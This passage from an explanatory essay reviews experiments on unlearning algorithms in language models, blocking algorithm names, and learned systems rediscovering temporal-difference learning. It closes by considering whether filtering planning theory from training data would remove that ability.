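Yang suggested starting with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. When a partial match fails, a simple program starts again one letter further along. Knuth–Morris–Pratt uses repetitions within the word to skip positions that can't match. Within a year, another group had tried it and 19 other algorithms.

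### Twenty algorithms, one at a time

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used three open models. Two were 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, "Thinking", which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and "Instruct", which answers more directly. The third was Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters. The researchers made a separate altered copy of each model for each algorithm, sixty copies in all, and each copy was meant to lack only that algorithm. They posted the study in April 2026 and have since revised it.

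To begin the unlearning, the researchers took questions about an algorithm, such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest routes from one place to all others, and replaced its name with a random string. The model replied that it didn't know any such algorithm. The researchers then put the real name back into these exchanges and trained the model on about 3,000 of them.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model on 40 to 60 questions, some about the algorithm by name and others about problems it solves. A second language model read each response and gave a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training also included about 20,000 ordinary mathematics and programming examples to preserve general skill. On new questions, the altered models revealed nothing about the algorithm 90% to 96% of the time on average. Dijkstra's algorithm was harder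 to suppress, with rates of 72% to 82%.

The researchers then gave each altered model a programming problem suited to the missing algorithm, along with the required speed and a Python interpreter. The model had up to 20 rounds to find a solution. After a failed submission, the same model acted as a verifier, explaining what was wrong without giving the solution. Each model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with step-by-step instructions.

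| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms.*

Nine of the 20 algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt, were never recovered by any model without hints. With step-by-step instructions, Qwen3 Thinking and Gemma recovered all 20 at least once, and Qwen3 Instruct recovered 16. That is a low bar, since one algorithm counted as recovered with only six successes in 128 attempts. Giving step-by-step instructions also tests whether a model can follow a method rather than find one.

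The models were more likely to recover the easier algorithms, as rated by Luogu, a site for programming exercises. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings, and none recovered any of the six with higher ones.

The one easy algorithm that the models never reinvented finds the item that makes up more than half of a list, using almost no memory. Gemma wrote a program for this task that checked 64 positions chosen by a fixed, random-looking rule and counted how often each item appeared. It would work on almost any list but fail on one designed to defeat it, so the researchers rejected it when they reviewed the accepted programs by hand. A zero in their results therefore means that a model found neither the algorithm nor an equivalent. The model may still have found a method good enough to use, which would matter more to someone worried about planning.

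### The dynamic programming methods

Four of the twenty algorithms are dynamic programming methods, though none involves chance. Kadane's algorithm finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. At each number it either extends the current stretch or starts a new one:

B(t) = x(t) + max( 0, B(t−1) )

If a shop's daily profits are 4, −6, 5, −1 and 3, the values of B are 4, −2, 5, 4 and 7. The best stretch is therefore the last three days, which total 7.

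The second method finds the shortest route through a network with no loops, working out the distance to each place from the distances to the places before it. The carter's three-week hire is a network of this kind, with one place for each combination of week and horse's condition, except that whether the horse tires is a matter of chance. This similarity makes the method the closest of the twenty to the Bellman equation for a problem with a last step.

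The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the shortest routes between all pairs of places by allowing one more place as a stopover at a time. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, named partly after Richard Bellman, finds the cheapest routes from one starting point even when some roads have negative costs:

D(v) = min over u of ( D(u) + w(u, v) )

Here D(v) is the lowest cost of reaching v, and w(u, v) is the cost of the road from u to v. This is the Bellman equation with costs instead of rewards and no uncertainty, worked forward from the start. Suppose a courier pays 4 to drive from the depot to Ashby and 5 to drive to Barton, but earns 3 for carrying a parcel from Barton to Ashby. The first pass gives costs of 4 for Ashby and 5 for Barton. The second lowers Ashby's cost to 2, because going through Barton costs 5 − 3.

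The table gives success rates without hints, before and after unlearning, with two other algorithms for comparison.

| Algorithm | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | 100% → 96% | 99% → 83% | 98% → 98% |
| Cheapest route, no loops | 59% → 70% | 22% → 28% | 88% → 94% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 74% → 42% | 52% → 1% | 91% → 97% |
| Bellman–Ford | 87% → 23% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 34% |
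| Hungarian | 45% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 82% → 0% |
| Strassen | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 61% → 0% |

Unlearning had little effect on Kadane's algorithm and no clear effect on the loop-free method. The models either easily rederived these or had never lost them. Unlearning affected Bellman–Ford most, which is odd because it closely resembles methods the same models had kept. The researchers ran the unlearning only once for each pair of model and algorithm, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

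A general hint raised the success rate on Bellman–Ford from 0% to 84% for Qwen3 Instruct and from 34% to 81% for Gemma. But a general hint can contain most of the algorithm. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm is to pick the unvisited place that seems closest to the start and use it to update its neighbours' distances.

The Hungarian algorithm assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost by adjusting a number attached to each worker and each job. Strassen's algorithm multiplies large tables of numbers by combining seven smaller multiplications instead of the obvious eight, and nothing in the problem suggests which seven to use. Neither version of Qwen3 could produce Strassen's algorithm without hints even before unlearning, so only Gemma's failure is informative. The four dynamic programming methods each need a single short recursion, as does the Bellman equation, which is a reason to expect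 the equation to be among the easier results to recover, but the experiment didn't include it.

### What happened when only the names were missing

In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged but prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. They blocked the tokens that begin the name, its common misspellings and the names of related algorithms, a total of 42 tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3 Thinking. They tested Qwen3 Thinking and Gemma again, along with two larger models of 27 and 31 billion parameters.

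Blocking tokens lowered average success by 23.2 percentage points, although it removed no knowledge from the models. Part of the fall probably came from blocking tokens that had other uses. Those blocked for Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, included "d" and "V", which programmers often use as variable names. But accuracy on general tests fell much less, by 3.7 points in programming and 6.0 in competition mathematics. The models had evidently been using the algorithms' names to recall the methods.

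This makes the failures after unlearning harder to interpret. Before the ban, Qwen3 Thinking and Gemma solved the problem for Pollard's rho, a method of factoring large numbers, in 75% and 88% of attempts. With the names blocked, both fell to zero, while the two larger models succeeded in 38% and 62% of attempts. Pollard's rho is one of the nine algorithms that were never reinvented after unlearning, so a model can score zero while still having the knowledge in its weights.

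For some dynamic programming methods, banning algorithm names lowered success rates more than unlearning did. Gemma found the shortest route through a loop-free network in 94% of attempts after unlearning but in only 54% with the names banned. For Floyd–Warshall, the figures were 97% and 70%. One plausible reason is that the ban also covered the names of related algorithms, which the unlearned model could still recall and adapt.

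### Recovery rates can be too high or too low

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent these algorithms, because any knowledge that survived the unlearning could only have helped. The rates are probably inflated. On some test questions, the models still revealed knowledge of the algorithms they were supposed to have forgotten. Each copy had also lost only one algorithm, so it could still use the rest of dynamic programming.

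The problem statement also helped. It specified the inputs, the required output and the required speed, so the model could infer that a method that fast existed. In one successful attempt, a copy of Qwen3 Thinking that had been made to forget Dijkstra's algorithm first considered Floyd–Warshall and Bellman–Ford, which were too slow. It then submitted a program that wrongly treated every road as having length 1. In the fourth round, it reasoned from the required speed that it had time to scan all the remaining places for the nearest one after each step, which was the idea it had been missing.

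But the unlearning could also have lowered the recovery rates. The language model that assigned rewards was instructed to give zero to any response that correctly stated the algorithm's core steps, even if "presented as a fresh derivation". Training therefore punished the models for rederiving the algorithm, which the recovery test later required. A model might have been able to reach the answer but have learned to avoid it.

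A failed attempt at the Dijkstra problem fits this explanation. In round 10, the model considered handling places in order of their current distance, which is the right idea, but dismissed it as belonging to Prim's algorithm, a method for a different problem. It then submitted Bellman–Ford again, and was still submitting it in round 20, when it suggested the speed requirement might be a mistake. This could be learned avoidance or ordinary confusion, and one attempt isn't enough to tell which.

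The step-by-step hints partly test whether forgetting an algorithm also damaged the model's general ability. A model that has lost only the idea should do about as well as the original once someone explains the method. With these hints, the altered copies of Qwen3 Thinking and Gemma did about as well as the originals or better on the four dynamic programming methods. On Bellman–Ford, for example, both altered copies scored 96%, compared with 59% and 73% for the originals. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the copies' low scores on these methods without hints.

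Other algorithms fail this check. Manacher's algorithm finds the longest stretch of text that reads the same in both directions. When given the steps, the original Qwen3 Thinking and Gemma succeeded in 99% and 94% of attempts, but the altered copies succeeded in only 31% and 16%. Some copies had also become worse at mathematics generally. Gemma's score on competition problems fell from 82% to 53% in the copy without the Hungarian algorithm. These cases are weak evidence about invention, and the recovery rate is not an upper limit for them.

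A better check would be to test each of the sixty altered copies on algorithms it had not been made to forget. A model that has forgotten Strassen's algorithm, for example, should still do well on Bellman–Ford. If it does badly, the cause is the training itself rather than the missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues do not appear to have reported this comparison.

Starting again helped more than persisting. Without the verifier, Qwen3 Thinking's answers became shorter after each failure and its average success fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. Using a stronger model as the verifier raised average success to 36.6%. Yet Qwen3 Thinking recovered ten algorithms in all three conditions, and with 128 attempts it had already found all ten by the end of the first round. Someone trying to get a missing theory out of a model would probably do better to run it many times than to keep prompting it for 20 rounds.

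### Whether unlearning removes a claim or only an answer

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026), Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested more directly whether unlearning removes the underlying knowledge. They used claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, in forms such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. If unlearning with one set removed the claim, the model should also fail the questions in the other.

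Unlearning mostly did not remove the underlying knowledge. In one test on computer science claims, it lowered the share of exactly correct answers by OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 94.2% to 58.2% on the questions it had trained on. On other questions about the same claims, the share barely changed, from 89.2% to 88.2%.

Forgetting did spread in some cases. With one method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 72% to 27% on the medical questions it had trained on and from 56% to 15% on the others. But the model also lost much other knowledge, and its score on a broad exam of school and university subjects fell from 65% to 47%.

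Zhao and colleagues used a different method, and its effect carried over to new questions about the same algorithm, a better result than Paul and colleagues usually saw. This doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because the reward depended only on what a model revealed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes unlearning as shifting a model's focus away from the key words in a question, which would hide the knowledge more than remove it.

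A model can infer even a fact it has truly lost from other facts it still knows. If it forgets which country a composer was born in, it may still know the town and which country the town is in. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the ways a fact can be inferred and removes a small set of supporting facts to block them all. Its experiments suggest that this produces deeper forgetting without much harm to the model's usefulness. Doing the same for the Bellman equation would mean removing mathematics that scientists need.

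### Evidence from stronger models

Results from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters are weak evidence of what the best models of October 2026 could rederive, since those are far better at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues mention FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), two systems built on language models that found algorithms better than the best human-designed ones for selected tasks. Zhao and colleagues also took the idea of a verifier from systems for research mathematics, including Aletheia, which in February 2026 worked on a set of research problems called FirstProof without human help.

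These results make it more likely that a strong model could prove the Bellman equation from its premises. But nobody had removed material about planning from the training data, so the results are not evidence that a model would do so without having read about planning. Stating the problem is also one of the harder steps in deriving planning theory, and in research mathematics someone has usually done that already.

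Invented physics tests a related ability, because a model can't simply recall the answers. In 2026, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out and apply the rules of three unfamiliar physical worlds. In the first, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops as soon as the push ends. The second followed Aristotle's physics, and the third had invented laws in four areas. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

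In the third world, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. A model that had never read about planning would have no standard theory to revert to, so it might make different errors. When a trial contained an earlier error, the models missed it on review at least two-thirds of the time, which would be a serious weakness in a long derivation.

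Disguising a known discovery is another way to block recall. In the test of rival scientific accounts mentioned earlier, a 20-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing once the researchers had replaced the names and symbols. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports one exception, relativity, which the model still identified every time, apparently because it recognized the algebra of the formula. On quasicrystals, which have no equally famous formula, its score fell from 100% to 50%. A disguised test of planning theory would face the same problem as the relativity test, because the Bellman equation is recognizable whatever letters it is written in.

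Panchekha's undated blog post *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes an informal trial with a stronger model. He simulated thirty years of observations of the Sun and Mars from Earth, told ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked for the simple rule behind them. After 67 minutes, the model had come close to a system in which Mars circles the Sun, but it never arrived at Kepler's ellipses. He suspects he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. When he told the model the answer, it took another 41 minutes to conclude that the data supported it.

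ChatGPT Pro had surely learned Kepler's laws, so its difficulty was in recognizing that they applied. A person takes the same step when describing a factory or a horse as a problem with states and actions. One trial can't show how often models fail at this step, and no one told the model what kind of system it was looking at.

### A more direct test

None of these experiments asked a model without sequential decision theory to produce it. The closest, the loop-free route problem, involves choices that affect later ones, but the results of each choice are certain. The answer is a single path, so a model could solve it without discovering that uncertain outcomes require a policy. The model also retained other shortest-path methods, which use nearly the same recursion.

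A better experiment would remove the shortest-path methods, Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning together. Filtering them out before pretraining would be cleaner than unlearning them, because the model would have no hidden knowledge of them and no habit of avoiding them. Vintage models have the same advantage, but the existing ones are too weak for their failures to be very informative.

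If pretraining were too expensive and researchers had to use unlearning, they could at least change the reward so that the model loses points for reciting the theory when asked about it, but not for deriving it from stated premises. They should also train a second copy of the model in the same way to forget an unrelated subject, such as sorting algorithms. If both copies then failed a problem like the carter's, the training itself would be the likely cause. If only the first failed, the researchers could add hints gradually, as with a vintage model, to find out which step it was missing.

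## Learning systems that arrived at temporal-difference learning

The unlearning experiments evaluated programs that models wrote. A system can also arrive at part of the theory without writing anything, if its internal estimates start to change in the way the theory prescribes. Researchers have looked mainly for temporal-difference learning, the rule by which the factory owner lowered the estimated value of a working machine as soon as it broke, without waiting to see what it would earn in later years.

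*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the temporal-difference rule as a combination of Monte Carlo methods and dynamic programming. The rule learns from experience, as Monte Carlo methods do, though those wait for the total reward of a complete run. It also corrects one estimate using another, as dynamic programming does, which is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping is the less obvious of the two ideas because the estimate it learns from may itself be wrong.

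Arthur Samuel used temporal-difference learning in a checkers program in 1959, long before Richard Sutton published a general account of it in 1988. Samuel's program is the earliest known use of the method in AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020).

### A search through 20,000 programs

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) had a computer search for a learning rule. Their agent used a neural network to give every action a number, and it took the action with the highest number except when exploring at random. The numbers meant nothing at the start. The search had to find a loss function, a formula used in training to measure how wrong the numbers are.

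Each candidate formula was a small program of at most 20 operations. The researchers supplied 26 kinds of operation, such as adding, taking a logarithm and finding the largest number in a list. The search started with 300 random programs. It repeatedly drew 25 programs from the population, added a randomly changed copy of the best one, and discarded the population's oldest program. A program's score was the reward that an agent earned while training with it. The search stopped evaluating programs that did badly at balancing a pole on a cart. In about three days, 300 processors tested some 20,000 programs, at roughly an hour of processor time each.

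When the tasks were balancing the pole and landing a spacecraft, the search found this loss:

( Q(s, a) − ( r + γ max over a′ of Q⁻(s′, a′) ) )²

Q⁻ is an older copy of the network, which the training process updates periodically. The formula is the squared temporal-difference error for Q-learning. The factory owner valued idling at 35 and then saw a sample worth 36, so the loss was 1. Reducing that loss moves the estimate towards 36.

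When balancing a pole was the only task, the search found the same formula without the discount factor γ. Both formulas earned the maximum score on the tasks used to find them. The search therefore found as much of the theory as its tasks rewarded, and balancing a pole did not require discounting.

The researchers say that the search learned the rule "from scratch". The first programs were random, but people had chosen the parts that the search assembled. Every program could use the reward, the next state and the discount factor, and the formula needs only seven operations. The older copy of the network is a standard device for keeping bootstrapped estimates stable, so nobody would think of supplying it without already knowing about bootstrapping.

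The search also worked less well on harder tasks. On five such tasks, including small mazes with locked doors and moving obstacles, searches that started from the known formula reached a final score 40% higher than searches that started from random programs. The rediscovery claim comes from the two easier tasks.

Searches that started from the known formula improved it. One of the resulting rules, DQNReg, adds a tenth of the estimate Q to the loss, which pushes all the estimates down. It scored 65,516 on the Atari video game Road Runner and 100 on Boxing, compared with 39,544 and 88 for the rule it started from. These scores are evidence that automated search can improve a known rule, but not that it can find one on its own. DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values in the tasks where the researchers checked them, yet the agents chose good actions, so a system can evidently plan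 well with an inaccurate value function.

Newer searches use language models to propose the changes. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8% over a standard algorithm on 17 simulated control tasks. Some of the gains are very uncertain. On an object-pushing task, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, give or take 1,875. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning can draw on it when proposing changes, so results like this one provide little evidence about rederivation.

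### Rules that chose what to predict

The search by Co-Reyes and colleagues could combine ready-made parts into a value function. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with less built in. In each state, the agents produced a probability for every action and 30 other numbers with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, shared by all the agents, determined how each agent updated both. The researchers adjusted this second network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward, a process called *meta-learning*.

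The agents were trained in 15 very simple environments. Some were grids with objects to collect or avoid, and others were chains of states in which the first action decided the reward at the end. An episode could last 2,000 steps, but the update network received only 20 steps at a time. A later reward could affect the update only if the 30 numbers at the end of those 20 steps carried some information about what lay ahead.

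The numbers came to encode that information. They grew large around squares with rewards, and the large values then spread to neighbouring squares, as in temporal-difference learning. The researchers trained a small network to predict a square's true value from its 30 numbers, and its predictions were almost as accurate as when it was given values learned by the standard method. It could also predict the square's value with future rewards discounted more heavily, which can't be worked out from a single value. The numbers ended up almost the same from two different random starting points.

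In another version, the agents learned an ordinary value function by temporal-difference learning, and only the policy update was left to discover. In this experiment, that version did worse than the one that also had to discover what to predict, so good performance did not require the textbook value function.

After training only in the simple environments, the rule produced agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games. It still performed worse than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm.

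The designers had again supplied a lot of the structure. At each step the update network received the reward, the discount factor, and the agent's 30 numbers for both the current state and the next. It processed each stretch of steps from last to first, as dynamic programming does. The researchers trained it with a policy gradient, so the training procedure relied on sequential decision theory even though they did not specify that the network should predict rewards. Training also became very unstable without several stabilizing measures.

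Google DeepMind later repeated the approach on a much larger scale in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. The team trained one update rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 games and simulated worlds. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used in training. Adding more varied environments made the rules stronger.

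The predictions in this larger experiment carried information about large rewards that were coming soon and about how uncertain the agent would be about its later actions. The second of these is not a value in the theory's sense. Textbooks don't describe this kind of prediction, so a filter aimed at the textbook theory would have no text about it to remove.

### Transformers trained on decision problems

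The agents described so far learned by changing their weights. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, can also learn from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) worked out what a simple transformer computes when it learns this way.

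Their transformers received a table of records from some process as the prompt, and no text. Each record gave a state, the discounted next state and the reward, and the transformers had to estimate the value of another state under a fixed policy. The researchers first proved that suitable weights would make each layer carry out one round of temporal-difference learning on all the records.

Suppose the prompt contains two records from the factory. In one, a working machine earns 10 and breaks. In the other, a broken machine costs 5 to repair and then works. The value estimates for the working and broken states both start at zero, and each layer moves each one halfway towards the reward plus 0.9 times the estimate for the next state.

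| After layer | Working machine | Broken machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −0.4 |

The first layer uses only the rewards. In the second, the broken machine's estimate rises because repair leads to a working machine, which now has a positive value. With many more layers, the estimates would settle at about 28.9 and 21.1, the correct values if a working machine always broke within the year, as it does in these records.

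The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer, starting from random weights, on 4,000 randomly generated problems. Its trained weights closely matched those in the proof. The researchers found the same behaviour in transformers with the more common kind of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a prompt) and on problems based on the pole and cart. They also proved that the same architecture could carry out a rival method, but training consistently produced temporal-difference learning.

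The rule did not appear if all the problems shared the same odds of moving between states, or the same way of describing states. This is probably because the network could then do well by storing facts about that one setting, so a general method brought no advantage.

This is very strong evidence about what the network computed, because the researchers could compare its weights with a proof, but it is weaker evidence that the network discovered the rule. Wang and colleagues trained the network by temporal-difference learning, so it learned to implement the same rule that was used to train it. Their prompt format also put the discounted next state beside the current one, ready for subtraction. The network estimated values but didn't choose any actions. Their theory explains only part of the result, since it covers a single layer and doesn't prove that training must arrive at the rule.

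### A temporal-difference signal in a language model

Language models are a different case, because in pretraining they learn only to predict text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for the temporal-difference rule inside Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

In their main test, the model played a short game through its prompt. It chose left or right to reach a state called Apple or Orange, which gave no reward, and then chose again to receive a reward. To do well, it had to credit the first choice with a reward that came after the second. The researchers ran 100 games of 30 rounds each, and chose randomly in the first seven rounds so that the model saw a range of outcomes.

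Llama scored well above chance and often found the best policy. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices with an error score of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a model based only on immediate rewards and 5,745 for one that only repeated past choices.

The researchers then applied sparse autoencoders, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical features, to each of Llama's 80 layers. The activity of one feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's temporal-difference error. Both jumped when a reward or change of state was unexpected. When the researchers switched off this one feature, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner.

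The switching test matters more than the correlation. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best match from the features of 80 layers. For comparison, they switched off the feature least correlated with the error in the same layer, and this did not make Llama play less like a Q-learner. But that feature may have been barely active during the game. Switching off a feature that was as active as the error-related one but unrelated to reward would have been a harder test.

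The game has only four endings, and the reward for each is fixed, so Llama could also have solved it more simply by finding the best ending in the prompt and working backwards. None of the three models of its behaviour appears to have included this kind of planning.

Another test is harder to explain that way, because it had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk around a network and had to predict the next word. Temporal-difference learning can predict which places the walk will visit later by treating visits as rewards. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error from that calculation, while the best match for surprise at the next word had a correlation of 0.18. Switching off the most closely matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

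Demircan and colleagues suggest that such a signal may help a model predict text by letting it build a more general picture of whatever produced the text. If so, a model could learn the calculation from ordinary writing, and a filter aimed at the theory would not prevent that. But Llama's training data came from across the internet and almost certainly included lessons on reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show how much Llama learned from those lessons and how much from stories, game records and other accounts of people learning from results.

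A cleaner comparison would be to train two models on the same corpus, except that the theory would be filtered out for one of them, and give both the Apple and Orange game. The models would have to be large, because the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 played at about chance level, even though it had probably read the Q-learning formula many times and could probably have written it out.

### Dopamine

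If animals use the rule, they are the clearest case of using it without being able to state it. Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys given drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the burst followed the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped at the time it was due. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) and Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that this pattern matches the temporal-difference error.

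Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed temporal-difference learning partly as a model of animal learning, so the match was not a coincidence between unrelated subjects. Some neuroscientists also dispute the match. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule in which a reward prompts the animal to learn which earlier events tended to come before it. Defenders of the temporal-difference account reply that it can fit such results if the model describes the animal's state correctly. That makes the theory hard to test, because researchers have to guess what the animal treats as its state.

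### What a text filter would leave in place

The artificial systems show that the temporal-difference rule is easy to find once someone has posed the problem. People who knew the theory gave these systems rewards, let them repeat the task thousands of times, and paid for the search or training. In most cases they also supplied the present state, the reward and the next state together, so the systems skipped one of the harder steps in deriving the theory.

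A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning gives it the same problem, whatever text it was trained on, and most developers now add such training after pretraining. Suppose a company filters every mention of the Bellman equation from a chemistry model's corpus, then rewards the model for completing twenty-step syntheses. The training favours any internal signal that tracks, at step three, whether the synthesis is going well. The agents trained by Co-Reyes and colleagues learned to compute values from rewards without any training text.

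The company could reward each step only for its immediate result. In temporal-difference learning, this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, and resembles the myopia that STEM AI would require. This stage of training would then do less to teach the model long-range values. But a rule that counts future rewards fit Llama's choices better than one that ignores them, and Llama had not been rewarded for playing games during pretraining. If that result holds for other models, pretraining on text may already produce some of the ability that the company hopes to avoid.

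A filter could still affect what such a model can tell people or build. A network that adjusts its own estimates correctly may, like a monkey, be unable to write down the rule, prove that it converges or program it into another system. To test this, an evaluator could have a filtered model play the Apple and Orange game and then ask it to write a program that learns to play any game of that kind. A model that won the game but couldn't write the program would have kept the ability without explicit knowledge of the theory.
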